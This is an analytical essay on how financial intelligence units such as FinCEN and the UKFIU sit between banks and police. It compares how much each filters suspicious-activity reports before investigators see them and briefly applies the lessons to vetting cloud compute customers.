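# Financial Intelligence Units as Buffers Between Banks and Police, and What Their Record Implies for Vetting Cloud Compute Customers

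## What does a financial intelligence unit do, and why does it stand between banks and police?

A financial intelligence unit (FIU) is a national body that receives reports of suspicious financial activity from banks and other businesses and analyses them. It passes information on to police, prosecutors and other authorities to help them detect terrorist financing and money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate money). Almost every country now has an FIU. The US unit is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, and Australia's is AUSTRAC.

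Financial intelligence units exist because banks hold information that police cannot see. A bank knows who its customers are and where their money comes from and goes, but it owes those customers confidentiality. Governments therefore passed laws requiring banks to report certain customers and transactions, and most chose to route the reports to a body outside the police. Officials often call that body a "buffer" between the financial sector and law enforcement. The word accurately describes the unit's position, but countries differ a great deal on whether the unit keeps anything back from investigators.

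### How a report travels from a bank to an investigator

In an invented case, a bakery has paid about €9,000 a month into its account for years. One March it receives four transfers of €40,000 each from foreign companies it has never dealt with, and within two days the owner sends nearly all of the money on to another country. Banks monitor accounts for such activity, usually with software that compares each transaction with preset rules and the customer's normal pattern. The bakery's transactions trigger an alert.

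An alert only prompts someone at the bank to look at a transaction. The IMF and World Bank's *Financial Intelligence Units* (2004), a handbook for governments setting up or improving a unit, describes how Colombia's banking rules distinguish "unusual" transactions from "suspicious" ones. A transaction is unusual if it does not fit the customer's profile or if it matches one of the bank's preset alerts. Staff then look for an economic and legal explanation. If they find one, for example that the baker has just sold a flat abroad, the matter ends inside the bank. If they find none, the transaction becomes suspicious and the bank must report it. This report is called a suspicious activity report or, in the law of many countries, a suspicious transaction report.

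Bank staff do not need to be anywhere near certain of a crime before they report a transaction. The IMF and World Bank handbook quotes a legal dictionary under which a suspicion can rest on "slight or no evidence". Some countries set a higher threshold when the handbook was published. Swiss law required a "founded" suspicion, and Australian law required reasonable grounds. The Netherlands did not require suspicion at all, and its banks had to report "unusual" transactions whether or not anyone connected them with an offence. A lower threshold means fewer missed crimes but more useless reports. The IMF and World Bank wanted as few suspicious transactions as possible to go unreported, with some limit on baseless reports, and they expected a large share of reports to have no link to crime. They also did not want banks to investigate beyond the basic facts. The system therefore produces weak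 reports by design, and someone has to sort them after the banks file them.

The report gives details of the customer and the transaction and explains why the bank is suspicious. The bank may not tell the baker about it. Lawyers call such a warning "tipping off" and say it is banned because a customer who knew could move the money out of reach or cover his tracks before an investigation got going. In exchange, the law protects banks that report in good faith from liability for breaking confidentiality, though the extent of this protection varies. Belgian law ruled out civil, criminal and disciplinary proceedings, whereas Dutch law allowed a claim if, in all the circumstances, the bank plausibly should not have reported. A baker who does not know that a report exists cannot bring such a claim or correct a mistake in the report.

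An analyst at the unit first checks the names, addresses and other details against information the unit already holds, such as earlier suspicious activity reports, records of large cash transactions and declarations of cash carried across borders. The analyst then searches public sources, such as company registers and credit reports, followed by government databases, which may include tax, police, immigration and vehicle records. Where national law allows it, the analyst can ask the bank for documents or contact other banks that handled related transactions. Because the bakery's money came from abroad, the unit may also ask its foreign counterparts about the companies that sent it. If two other banks have already reported one of those companies, the bakery begins to look like part of a larger scheme. By the end, the original report may be only a small part of the file.

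That file then goes to police or prosecutors, unless the analyst concludes that nothing in it is suspicious. When a unit receives more reports than its staff can handle, it ranks them and works on the most important. The rest stay in its database as what the IMF and World Bank call "sleeping data", which may become useful months or years later when a new report matches it. So if a unit has not passed on a report, that does not necessarily mean anyone has judged it harmless.

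### Reports that involve no suspicion

Many countries also require threshold reports, which banks must file for any transaction above a set amount or of a set type, whether or not it looks suspicious. American banks report cash transactions that exceed $10,000 in a day. In 2004 Canada and Australia had similar rules for cash, with thresholds of 10,000 in their own dollars. Both also collected reports of international wire transfers, Canada for those above the same amount and Australia for those of any amount. Threshold reports can produce leads on their own, and they help investigators trace money once they have a suspect.

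Financial intelligence units receive far more reports of transactions above a fixed amount than reports of suspicious activity. The Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2026), from the international association of financial intelligence units, counts 22.6 million suspicious activity reports received by members in 2024. Members also received 852 million reports of transactions above a fixed amount, such as wire transfers, and 305 million reports of large cash deposits and withdrawals. The gap is smaller in the United States, where FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions.

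Bank staff filter suspicious activity reports by judging which transactions look suspicious, but they file threshold reports without making that judgment. A database of threshold reports must therefore cover mostly people and firms doing lawful business, and anyone with permission to search it can look up many people whom no bank ever suspected.

### Receipt, analysis and dissemination

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and assesses how well countries meet them, has formal names for the steps of the bakery case. Its *Recommendation 29*, as published by its Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, gives every unit three core functions: receipt, analysis and dissemination.

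Receipt means that the unit is the central agency that collects reports from reporting entities, which are the banks and other businesses required by law to file them. These reports must include suspicious activity reports, and national law may add threshold reports. The unit should also be able to demand further information from reporting entities and have timely access to financial, administrative and police records.

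A financial intelligence unit's analysis should "add value" to the information it receives. The unit may examine each report individually or focus on a selection, depending on the volume. It may use software, though FATF holds that software cannot fully replace human judgment. The Council of Europe's *Financial Intelligence Units* also argues that a unit adds value through its analysis, because it can compare a bank's suspicion with information the bank never had.

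FATF asks for two kinds of analysis. In operational analysis, an analyst identifies particular people, assets and networks, traces particular transactions, and works out how they connect with a possible crime, as in the bakery case. (The 2004 handbook treated the initial gathering of data on a case as a separate "tactical" level, though some units already counted it as operational.) Strategic analysis looks for trends and patterns across many reports to help governments and the units themselves judge threats and set policy. For FinCEN's *Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion Linked to Suspected Human Smuggling*, for example, analysts reviewed reports from 2023 to 2025 and identified recurring signs, including transfers along common migration routes and heavy cash activity near the southwestern border of the United States. Banks found the $5 billion suspicious, but nobody had shown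 that all of it came from smuggling. Strategic analysis doesn't have to name any customers, so a unit can publish it.

Dissemination means sending information or analysis to other authorities. A unit may do this on request, or on its own initiative when it has grounds to suspect a crime. According to CFATF's text, dissemination on the unit's own initiative should be "selective", so that recipients can focus on relevant cases. When police request information, the unit still decides whether to analyse or send it.

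### From a few agencies to 186

Governments set up the first units before there was any international rule about them. In the 1980s, governments fighting the drug trade decided to go after its profits, and a United Nations convention on trafficking adopted the idea in 1988. Police forces had little access to financial information, and once banks began to disclose their suspicions, a central office had to process the disclosures. Australia and the United States set up the agencies now known as AUSTRAC and FinCEN around 1990. FATF's first recommendations, from 1990, referred only to "competent authorities", which could be any agency a government picked, and each country built the kind of unit that suited it.

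The agencies held their first international meeting on 9 June 1995, according to the Egmont Group's charter (2025). They met in the Egmont-Arenberg Palace in Brussels, which gave the group its name. About a dozen took part in the early network, and FinCEN's *The Egmont Group of Financial Intelligence Units* notes that they were then called "financial disclosure units". They wanted to exchange information across borders, so they had to agree on who counted as a counterpart, and in 1996 they adopted a definition based on the three core functions. FATF drew on this work in 2003, when it first explicitly told countries to establish a unit.

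The Egmont Group had 94 members in 2004. FinCEN counted 182 in its 2025 fiscal year, and the total reached 186 in July 2026, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eswatini, Madagascar and Rwanda joined, according to the group's *2026 Egmont Plenary, Baku, Azerbaijan Co-Chairs’ Statement* (2026).

### The original case for a buffer

Governments had no agreed model in the early 1990s and split over where to put the unit. Some saw it as an extra tool for detectives and placed it with police or prosecutors. Others wanted to keep it separate from law enforcement, for reasons the IMF and World Bank set out.

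A bank that notices an odd transaction seldom has hard evidence of a crime. If it can report only to the police, it may hold back, for fear that a guess will turn into an accusation based on a misreading of the facts, and because customers may not like a bank with a standing link to the police. A body separate from the police should make banks more willing to report. Their willingness matters even when the law makes reporting compulsory, because suspicion is a judgment, and a bank that would rather not report can often persuade itself that there was nothing to suspect.

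The unit would test the suspicion in each report and pass the case to investigators only if it held up, so weak suspicions would never become police files. Banks would also know that the unit passed on only cases of money laundering and terrorist financing, whereas if the police ran the unit, detectives could use a report to investigate any crime.

Another reason for putting a specialised unit between banks and police was that police might lack the financial knowledge to discuss complicated transactions with banks. The unit would have that knowledge, and its staff would add context from their own sources, so investigators would get more than one bank's limited view.

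The IMF and World Bank also listed the disadvantages of placing the unit outside the police. Police may be slower to freeze money or arrest a suspect when the report has to pass through another agency first. Such a unit usually lacks legal powers to obtain evidence, and unless it is truly independent, it is closer to politicians. A police unit reacts faster and makes the most investigative use of each report.

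The claim about bankers is a prediction about behaviour, and the handbook's own country profiles do not clearly support it. Slovenia, which had placed its unit in the finance ministry, received 79 suspicious activity reports in 2003. The United Kingdom, whose unit belonged to the National Criminal Intelligence Service, received about 100,000. Britain has roughly thirty times as many people as Slovenia, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. This comparison cannot refute the claim, because the countries differed in too many other ways. London is a financial centre, and British law had the unit give or refuse consent to transactions that banks had reported. But the comparison does show that a unit can sit with law enforcement and still receive many reports. The other two arguments, about weak suspicions and about expertise, depend less on how bankers feel than on what the unit does with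 the reports it receives.

### Three meanings of "buffer"

The Egmont Group's *Financial Intelligence Units*, a short guide to the four institutional models, uses the word "buffer" only for the administrative model, in which the unit is a central authority separate from police and courts. Of the 139 units that answered the group's 2025 survey, 102 follow that model. The model describes a unit's place in government, but what an investigator can see depends on other arrangements, and people tend to use "buffer" for three of these without distinguishing them.

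A unit may have sole custody of the raw reports, as the banks filed them. Police and other agencies then cannot search or copy the database themselves. Practitioners sometimes call a unit "closed-box" when the law narrowly limits what it may disclose.

A unit may also select which cases to pass on and who receives them. The bakery's file goes to the police because an analyst thought it should, while a hundred other files stay with the unit.

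Finally, a unit may send investigators only its analysts' conclusions and keep the bank's report and the documents behind it. Slovenia's unit sent police and prosecutors a report with documentation when it suspected money laundering, but sent information without documentation when it found signs of corruption or another serious offence.

A unit can have one of these arrangements without the others. A unit with sole custody may forward nearly everything it receives, which delays the reports but hardly sorts them. A unit that selects carefully may still attach the bank's full report to every case it sends. Analysts may write excellent studies while other agencies search the same raw reports directly, as FinCEN allows selected agencies to do. The studies then add to what investigators know without restricting their access to the reports. The other arrangements depend on sole custody, because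 once investigators can search the raw reports, withholding a report or sending only conclusions has little effect.

The original arguments for financial intelligence units do not all require the same arrangement. A unit can keep weak suspicions from the police only if it alone holds the banks' reports and chooses which ones to pass on. Reassuring banks probably requires the same, at least once they find out who reads their reports. Providing expertise requires neither, since specialists can add context to reports that detectives can already read. A unit can therefore be very useful to the police, and deserve its budget, without filtering what they see.

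International rules leave countries considerable freedom in how their units share intelligence. FATF wants dissemination to be selective but does not prescribe a model. The Egmont Group's charter, as revised in November 2025, is more specific. A unit must be able to decide who receives its intelligence and in what format, and it must control access to its computer systems, including access by the ministry or police force that houses it. Existing members have until 30 November 2028 to implement the revised provisions. A unit could still choose to open its database to outside agencies, because it would be controlling access as the charter requires.

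The same design choice has come up for cloud computing, the business of renting out processing power over the internet. Providers, like banks, hold confidential information about their customers, and governments have an interest in knowing who is renting enough computing power to build advanced AI systems. Some people propose an intermediary that would vet those customers and tell regulators only the result, making it a buffer in all three senses.

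## Does a unit's institutional model decide who sees the raw reports?

A unit's institutional model does not decide who sees the raw reports, since units in similar places in government give investigators very different access to them. FinCEN is separate from the police but lets selected agencies search its database. The Dutch unit sits within the national police and keeps most raw reports from detectives. The model matters more for things such as how quickly police can freeze money and how easily a minister can put pressure on the unit.

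### The four models

The Egmont Group calls the administrative unit a "buffer" between banks and police, and lists three other models. A law-enforcement unit works alongside police systems and supports several agencies, whose powers to investigate money laundering may overlap or compete. A judicial unit is part of the judicial branch, so a bank's report can quickly lead to a seizure, search or arrest. A hybrid unit combines elements of at least two models and links banks with both police and judicial authorities.

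The 2004 handbook by the IMF and World Bank lists these advantages and drawbacks:

| Model | Advantages | Drawbacks | Examples in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Banks more willing to report; a neutral, specialised contact for them; easy exchange with every type of foreign unit | Possible delay before a freeze or arrest; fewer powers to obtain evidence; closer political supervision | United States, Australia, Canada, Netherlands |
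| Law-enforcement | No new agency to build; fast police reaction; fullest investigative use of reports; access to criminal intelligence and to channels such as Interpol | More attention to investigation than prevention; banks possibly reluctant to report; police may lack financial expertise; usually no reports of large cash transactions; usually a formal investigation before banks hand over more data | United Kingdom, Sweden, Germany |
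| Judicial | More independence from politicians; reports go straight to an authority that can investigate or prosecute; immediate use of judicial powers | Most drawbacks of the law-enforcement model; possible difficulty exchanging information with non-judicial units | Luxembourg, Cyprus |
| Hybrid | An attempt to combine the advantages of the others | None listed | Denmark, Norway |

The handbook calls this classification "to a certain degree, arbitrary", and it lists Jersey and Guernsey as both law-enforcement and hybrid units. In some administrative units, officers on loan from police or regulators keep the powers of their home agency, which also blurs the boundary with the police. More importantly, none of the definitions covers whether a detective outside the unit may search its database.

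### The British unit and its 4,825 outside readers

The United Kingdom's unit, the UKFIU, is clearly a law-enforcement unit, because it is part of the National Crime Agency (NCA), which investigates serious and organised crime. FATF's *MER United Kingdom 2018* (2018), an evaluation of the country's defences against money laundering, gives an unusually exact account of who can read the UKFIU's reports.

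In 2017, 4,825 accredited users could search the database themselves. They worked in 77 organisations, including local police forces, the tax authority and the NCA's own investigation teams. They could see a new report seven days after it arrived, and could open 99.6% of the 2.3 million reports on file.

The unit withheld the remaining 0.4%, roughly 9,000 reports, from general search because it considered them sensitive. It could email a sensitive or urgent report directly to a chosen contact in the relevant agency. Requests from foreign units stayed in a system that only the UKFIU's own officers could open. Authorities without direct access could ask the unit for a "sanitised" intelligence report based on its analysis. So the British unit had sole custody of most reports only for the first week, selected recipients only for a small number of sensitive reports, and shared only its conclusions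 with authorities that lacked direct access.

Access has not narrowed since. The unit is moving investigators to a new search service, which had more than 1,600 users by May 2026, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs in Action* (2026). Every organisation that already had permission to use the reports can join, and the older systems are still running.

British officials call this a distributed model, because each agency analyses the reports for itself. The police still have to sort the reports, but they do it after reading them. In the year to April 2017, Scottish police reviewed 21,900 reports and developed 1,900 of them, about 9%, for information or further investigation. A unit that filtered well might have sent them much the same 1,900 cases, but the police would not have read the other 20,000.

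FATF regarded direct access as a particular strength. Investigators did not have to wait for the unit to send them something, so they checked the database routinely. Agencies opened reports more than 1.5 million times in 2017. Britain kept no comprehensive statistics on results, so the evaluators could not say what came of this and relied on case studies and interviews instead.

Others doubt that police used the reports so routinely. *No Rest for the Wicked*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, disputes FATF's finding that police at every level used the reports as standard practice. Transparency International UK (2018), an anti-corruption group, put the share of reports reviewed by a human officer at only 10%. This figure is compatible with 1.5 million views, because many investigators may open the same report and a detective searching for a known suspect doesn't see the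 reports about other people.

The main weakness of leaving analysis to the agencies is that crimes outside their own cases can go unnoticed. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *UK scores highly on anti-money laundering review* (2018) quotes FATF's criticism that the UK unit "misses the opportunity to search for criminal activity" that agencies overlook when they mine the database for their own cases. An administrative unit that reads reports centrally is supposed to find such crimes.

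The UKFIU does screen reports for terrorist financing, which gives some idea of what central reading can add. In 2015 it received 1,082 reports of suspected terrorist financing but sent 1,899 related reports to counter-terrorism police, most likely because analysts found connections in reports that banks had filed for other reasons. In 2024–25 the unit sent 1,101 reports to counter-terrorism police, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*.

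Since 2020 the UKFIU has also had an intelligence development team that looks for cases in the reports and takes them to investigators. The team has staff in each regional organised crime unit in England and Wales. The National Crime Agency reports that by early 2026 the team had caused or been instrumental in almost 150 arrests and had achieved 40 convictions. The government has agreed to double the team's size. The numbers are small compared with the volume of reports, but they suggest that investigators with full access to a database still need someone to find cases in it for them.

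### Asking for a defence

The UKFIU's one strong power of decision is over transactions. In Britain, a bank that goes ahead with a transaction it suspects may commit a money laundering offence. It can protect itself by holding the transaction and asking the unit for a "defence against money laundering". The NCA, acting through the unit, then has a strict time limit to grant or refuse the request. The unit used to call this "consent", but dropped the word because too many firms thought they were simply asking for permission.

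After a refusal, investigators have 31 days to act, and since a 2017 change in the law they can ask a court for longer. They first used that power for a $500 million transaction. The unit's analysts had noticed links to a politically exposed person (someone with a prominent public role) and asked the NCA's corruption investigators for advice. The NCA suspected somebody was embezzling the money from another country. The unit refused the defence and kept refusing while investigators made enquiries abroad, until the money could safely return to the account it came from.

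Firms made 57,666 such requests in 2024–25, about 7% of all reports, according to the insolvency practitioners' professional body (IPA, *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance*, 2026). Decisions took 2.8 days on average, and refusals kept a record £382.6 million from suspects, according to a regulator of legal professionals (CILEx Regulation, *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025*, 2026). Most requests succeed. In 2016–17 the unit refused 1,301 of 19,445, about one in fifteen.

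This does not restrict what investigators see, although it resembles filtering. The unit sends them defence requests at once, without the seven-day wait that applies to ordinary reports. In a recent case described by the National Crime Agency, a bank had decided to drop a customer it suspected of working in Britain illegally. It asked for a defence before releasing the balance of just over £10,000. The unit passed the request to a law enforcement agency that had never heard of the customer. The agency obtained a freezing order, and a full investigation ended in the forfeiture of more than £20,000 across several accounts.

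Such cases appear to be growing more common. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report* (2024) records a 61% rise in refusals in cases that were new to law enforcement. For a police-based system this is a success, because the reports are producing leads. But it also means that police learn of a bank's suspicion before anyone independent has tested it, which advocates of a buffer wanted to avoid.

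### Too many reports for the staff

In 2004 the British unit had about 120 staff and received about 100,000 reports a year. By 2016–17 it received 441,953. FATF's *United Kingdom* (2022), a follow-up to the evaluation, puts the staff at 81 before a recent expansion to 141. Before the expansion, the workload had risen from about 830 reports per staff member to about 5,500. FATF called 141 "still insufficient" and noted that an evaluation more than fifteen years earlier had recommended 200. Firms filed 866,616 reports in 2024–25, which would be more than 6,000 per person with a staff of 141.

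The shortage of staff and the open database are connected, because a unit with so few people could not read every report before releasing it, and a closed database would leave most reports unread by anyone. But the government had also chosen a small role for the unit, and FATF described the limit on its analysis as a "deliberate policy decision". *FATF follow up report and technical compliance re-rating of the UK* (2022), from the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, reports that after the 2022 review the country was compliant or largely compliant with 39 of FATF's 40 recommendations and only partially compliant with the one on financial intelligence units. The government's choice led to that lower rating. FATF criticised the unit for doing too little analysis but still counted police access as a strength.

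Britain also provides some evidence on whether banks hold back when police can read their reports. Reports more than tripled between 2011–12 and 2024–25, while thousands of investigators had access. But banks had little choice, because failure to report is a crime in Britain, and a bank that fears prosecution may file many reports even if it doesn't trust the people who read them. Lawyers and accountants face the same law, and police can read their reports too, but in 2024–25 the legal sector filed only about 0.4% of the total and accountants 0.7%. FATF thought weak supervision of these professions might be a reason. We can't tell from these counts whether banks would write more candidly if their readers were more discreet.

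### Sweden and Luxembourg

The handbook puts Sweden's unit, Finanspolisen, in the same class as Britain's. Finanspolisen is also part of the police, but that does not entitle every Swedish detective to read its files. Under the Egmont Group's revised charter, the rest of the police force counts as an outside agency and sees only what the unit sends it or allows it to search. British investigators have wide access because Britain chose to give it to them, and another police unit can choose differently.

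Luxembourg and Cyprus are the handbook's main examples of units run by prosecutors. In this model, the bank's report usually goes to the prosecutor's office. If initial inquiries support the suspicion, the office can open an investigation and use judicial powers straight away. The model comes from continental legal systems in which prosecutors belong to the judiciary and direct the police in criminal investigations.

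In a prosecutor's unit, the authority that reads the report may also bring charges, so at least in theory such a unit is less of a buffer than a police unit. Yet the IMF and World Bank thought it could work well in countries with very strict bank secrecy, where banks may cooperate only if they have a direct link to a judicial authority. In many countries bankers also trust the judiciary because it is independent. If that is right, banks care less about how many steps separate them from a prosecutor than about whether they trust whoever opens the report. The police also may not see the report while the prosecutor has it, since they need it only once the prosecutor gives them a case to investigate.

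### Who controls the unit

Units of every model need operational independence, meaning they can choose and carry out their own work without interference from ministers, host agencies or the industries that report to them. The Egmont Group's *Understanding FIU Operational Independence and Autonomy* (2018) set out the conditions for this as guidance, explicitly not as a new standard. In November 2025 the group added eighteen binding requirements to its charter, several of them taken almost word for word from the paper.

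Several of the requirements concern money and staff. The unit must have an adequate budget and decide how to spend it. Its head hires the staff, and a host agency cannot reassign them without the head's approval. Governments must choose the head on merit and may dismiss that person only for documented poor performance or breach of duty. A unit inside a larger body also needs its own premises and servers. The requirements also cover travel, because a ministry that refuses to let staff attend meetings abroad can cut a unit off from its foreign partners.

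The unit alone must decide which reports to analyse, who receives its intelligence and when to close a case. Under the 2018 paper, politicians may set broad strategy and budget priorities, and parliaments and ministers may review how well a unit performs, but none of them should have a say in these decisions.

The paper describes what can happen without such protections. In a 2014 complaint, a unit alleged that the president of another country had publicly disclosed information it had sent to that country's unit in confidence. The receiving unit answered to the attorney general, who had been given the information, but it blamed an employee whose husband worked for the president. In another country, local police kept the head of the unit out of its offices and allegedly entered the database to destroy information about important corruption and terrorism cases. The Egmont Group disconnected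 that unit from its secure network, later reconnected it, and eventually suspended it because the government had not done enough to separate the unit from its host agency.

In these cases the danger came from inside the government. Barring detectives from the database would not have been enough, because a unit that is closed to every investigator can still leak to the president's office.

Belgium tried to protect its unit's budget from politics by making banks, insurers and other reporting entities fund it. When the 2004 handbook appeared, they paid the unit's whole cost, about €2.4 million in 2003, under a ceiling that the finance and justice ministers agreed each year. The IMF and World Bank saw this as protection from political budget-making, but no other country had copied it. It also makes the unit dependent on money from the firms whose reports it handles, although the law obliges them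 to pay.

A unit can be independent and still let police search its database. In 2018 FATF urged Britain to make the UKFIU fully independent in its operations and also praised police access to the unit's reports. The charter could still cause problems for Britain. In 2017 about 900 NCA staff who were outside the unit's closed system could search the reports alongside other NCA intelligence. Such an arrangement meets the new requirements only if the unit, not the NCA, controls who may log in.

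### Does one model work better?

The Egmont Group reviewed 50 evaluations of national systems that FATF and its regional counterparts had published by May 2018. It found that evaluators praised and criticised the independence of units "regardless of the legal system and/or type of FIU". Units inside a larger organisation, whether a central bank, a regulator or a police force, often had trouble controlling their staff and budgets. An administrative unit in a central bank may therefore have more in common with a police unit than their different labels suggest.

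This is weak evidence about effectiveness. The review covers the United States, Australia, Canada, Switzerland and Sweden, but not Britain, Germany, the Netherlands or Luxembourg. It does not give separate results for each model or compare how many useful cases the units produced. It also relies on what evaluators chose to write down, and where they worried about the powers of governing boards, they had found no actual interference. The Egmont Group is an association of units, so it has an obvious interest in their autonomy. The review gives no reason to prefer one model, but it could easily have missed a real difference in performance.

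A fair comparison would be difficult in any case because countries did not choose their models at random. A government that already trusted its police with financial secrets was more likely to house the unit within the police, and such a country might get good results under any model.

### Checking the label against access

On access to raw reports, a few well-known units are enough to show how little the label predicts:

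| Where the unit sits | Outside agencies can search the database | The unit withholds most raw reports |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the police | United States, Australia | Canada |
| Inside a police body | United Kingdom | Netherlands, Switzerland |

Every combination of institutional model and police access to raw reports exists. Canada and the United States both have administrative units, but an American agent may be able to search for a bank's report that a Canadian officer could read about only if the unit disclosed it. FinCEN, the American unit, does not hold back more than the Dutch unit, although the word "buffer" would lead a reader to expect that it does.

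The labels also go out of date or depend on who is classifying. The handbook listed the Netherlands as administrative in 2004, when the ministries of finance and justice paid for its unit. The unit has since moved into the police but still decides for itself what to release, so "administrative" and "police" each describe part of it. Germany was on the law-enforcement list and later transferred its unit to customs. The Egmont Group's survey count of administrative units also doesn't show how many of them let police search their files.

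## How much does FinCEN filter before American investigators see a report?

FinCEN filters very little. It decides which agencies may search its database, but investigators at those agencies can look up any report in it, including reports that nobody at FinCEN has read. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports, and it sent out about 540 analytical reports. Other agencies searched the raw reports almost 64 million times that year.

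*Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that the law requires FinCEN to run a government-wide service that gives agencies access to the reports. FinCEN's director said in 2019 that agencies must use the reports to the greatest extent possible. The figures above therefore reflect what Congress intended rather than a failure to filter. FinCEN collects all the reports, lets approved users search them, and does a small amount of analysis, writing a few hundred studies a year.

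### Four routes from the database to an investigator

Most agencies use BSA Search, a secure web tool named after the Bank Secrecy Act, the law that requires the reports. An agency first signs a memorandum of understanding with FinCEN, which sets out how its staff may use and must protect the reports. Its investigators can then search the complete database by name, date of birth or other details. They usually search every type of report at once, so a query about the owner of the invented bakery would return his bank's suspicious activity report along with any cash report that names him. They can also upload lists of names and set alerts for new reports on a person of interest. In fiscal 2025, 464 agencies had access and ran 2.52 million searches. The agencies included police, prosecutors, regulators and national security agencies.

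Some federal agencies have a second route, called Agency Integrated Access, which lets them download the reports in bulk to their own computers and combine them with their own files. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) counted nine such agencies in March 2023, including the FBI and IRS Criminal Investigation (IRS-CI), the branch of the tax authority that investigates tax crime and money laundering.

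This small group ran 61.38 million searches in fiscal 2025, which is 96% of the total and about 168,000 a day. People can hardly have typed all of those, and many probably come from automated searches like the FBI's. FBI officials told GAO that their software searches every report to identify new cases. Once a month the bureau also checks the database for reports that bear on open cases and emails the results to the agents in charge. The FBI's software therefore searches an American bank's suspicious activity report whether or not anyone at FinCEN has looked at it.

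Investigators whose agency has no access can ask FinCEN, or a coordinating agency in their state, to run a search for them. State coordinators require a case number, so a detective must already have opened a formal investigation and can't use the reports to find new leads. If the first results point to another name, the detective has to make another request. GAO estimated that only 4% to 8% of the more than 15,000 state and local police departments asked for a search in 2018, yet about 87% of large local departments and 24% of smaller ones had staff assigned to financial crime.

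The last route is FinCEN's own analysis, where FinCEN does choose what to send. The 540 reports can't be converted into a pass-through rate, because each may draw on one suspicious activity report or on thousands. FinCEN's analysts used 33,904 reports for a September 2026 public study of digital asset scams, according to *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster. If every report open to an outside search counted as passed through, the rate would be close to 100%.

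FinCEN is much more of a buffer for foreign investigators. Only American agencies, such as the FBI, can query the database directly through BSA Search, so a detective in Lyon has to go through the French unit, which asks FinCEN. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN received 1,131 requests from foreign units and sent 1,115 responses. It also sent 359 unsolicited disclosures.

### Teams that read new reports district by district

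Searches for known suspects miss the reports about everyone else, so American agencies have set up teams to review suspicious activity reports (SARs). These "SAR review teams" include federal, state and local investigators and cover all 94 federal judicial districts. They usually meet monthly to go through their district's SARs, pick out cases and coordinate the follow-up.

As in Britain, the sorting happens only after law enforcement can read the reports. Working by district probably also makes nationwide schemes harder to spot, because their transactions may look minor in each place.

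Some agencies also screen reports nationally for their investigators. Officials at three of the six federal agencies that GAO studied said they periodically run formal searches of the database for particular crimes or areas and pass the results to their investigators. Among staff at the six agencies who used the reports, 68% had at least occasionally found relevant ones through a referral or alert.

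According to FinCEN, law enforcement agencies had reviewed at least 60% of all suspicious activity reports by December 2019. This figure can't be compared with the 10% for Britain, which counted only reports that a human officer had reviewed. FinCEN's system registers views and downloads, and a user can download up to 5,000 reports in one session without opening them, so the share that a person has read could be lower than 60%. It could also be higher, because the system doesn't track what happens inside agencies that hold their own copies.

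### Which agencies get in

FinCEN restricts which agencies can read reports directly rather than filtering the reports themselves. An agency that wants direct access must apply, and FinCEN scores the application on factors including the number of staff, the number of searches they might run, and the agency's location and priorities. Between 2015 and 2018 it received 103 applications and turned down about 39% of them. Officials said they limited access because of the cost of overseeing more users and the risk of improper access.

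The result is very uneven, as GAO's figures for 2018 show:

| Type of agency | Had direct access to the database |
|---|---|
| Federal law enforcement agencies | About 85% |
| State police | 49 of 51 |
| State attorney general offices | 20 of 52 |
| State revenue offices with criminal investigators | 8 of 35 |
| The 50 largest local police departments | 29 of 50 |
| All local law enforcement agencies | Under 1% |

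The figure for local agencies somewhat understates their access, because a local officer who joins a federal task force may be able to use the database for the task force's work. Many small departments would also have little use for it. But some of the gaps are hard to defend. Two of Ohio's largest cities had among the highest financial crime rates in the state, but only one of their police departments had direct access. Twenty-six federal law enforcement agencies also lacked direct access, including at least two that investigate financial crime and terrorism.

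FinCEN also did little to help the agencies it left out. It had not identified which of them could benefit from the reports and had no educational material for them. Of the five state coordinators GAO interviewed, four had tried to promote the reports, with little time or money to do so, and one had never considered it. GAO recommended written policies to encourage wider use of the reports, and FinCEN agreed.

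In both December 2018 and fiscal 2025, 464 agencies had access. Individual agencies may have gained or lost it in between, but access has evidently not spread to thousands of local departments.

These gaps filter reports by where an investigator works, regardless of how strong the suspicion is. A strong report may not reach a detective whose city lacks access, while a federal agent can read reports of any strength.

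### The controls that remain

FinCEN regulates how people use the database. Each agency must run background checks on new users, and signing an agreement does not give everyone in the agency an account. FinCEN inspects agencies every year and monitors searches for irregularities. It trained 15,300 users in fiscal 2025, up from about 8,000 in fiscal 2019.

Such controls can catch an officer who looks up a neighbour, but they don't stop an officer with a proper purpose from reading about someone who has done nothing wrong, because the agreements allow that. FinCEN also doesn't track how agencies use the reports they have downloaded, and instead requires them to keep their own logs. Since 96% of searches take place on those agencies' systems, FinCEN can directly monitor only the remaining 4%.

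Investigators can also get the bank's supporting documents without a subpoena. The bank keeps these documents when it files a report, but must hand them over if a law enforcement agency asks. Tighter restrictions apply later in a case. In 2003, the Justice Department told investigators and prosecutors to treat a suspicious activity report much like information from a confidential source. An investigator may therefore use a report to find a suspect's accounts, obtain the bank records, and give the prosecutor only those records, so the prosecutor may never learn that the report existed.

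FinCEN can restrict access when it decides to. In June 2026, *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information* (Cohn, 2026) reported that FinCEN had limited federal agencies' access to a separate database on who owns companies, amid lawsuits and rule changes.

A database of this size also attracts intruders. In November 2026 FinCEN disclosed that someone had gained unauthorized access to some of its systems (ABC News, *Treasury's FinCEN says 'cybersecurity incident' includes 'unauthorized access' of some systems*, 2026). It took systems offline but kept the portal for filing reports running (Otto, *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*, 2026). A unit that shared nothing with the police would face the same danger, but integrated access adds to it because every agency that downloads the reports creates another copy to protect.

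### What investigators get from searching for themselves

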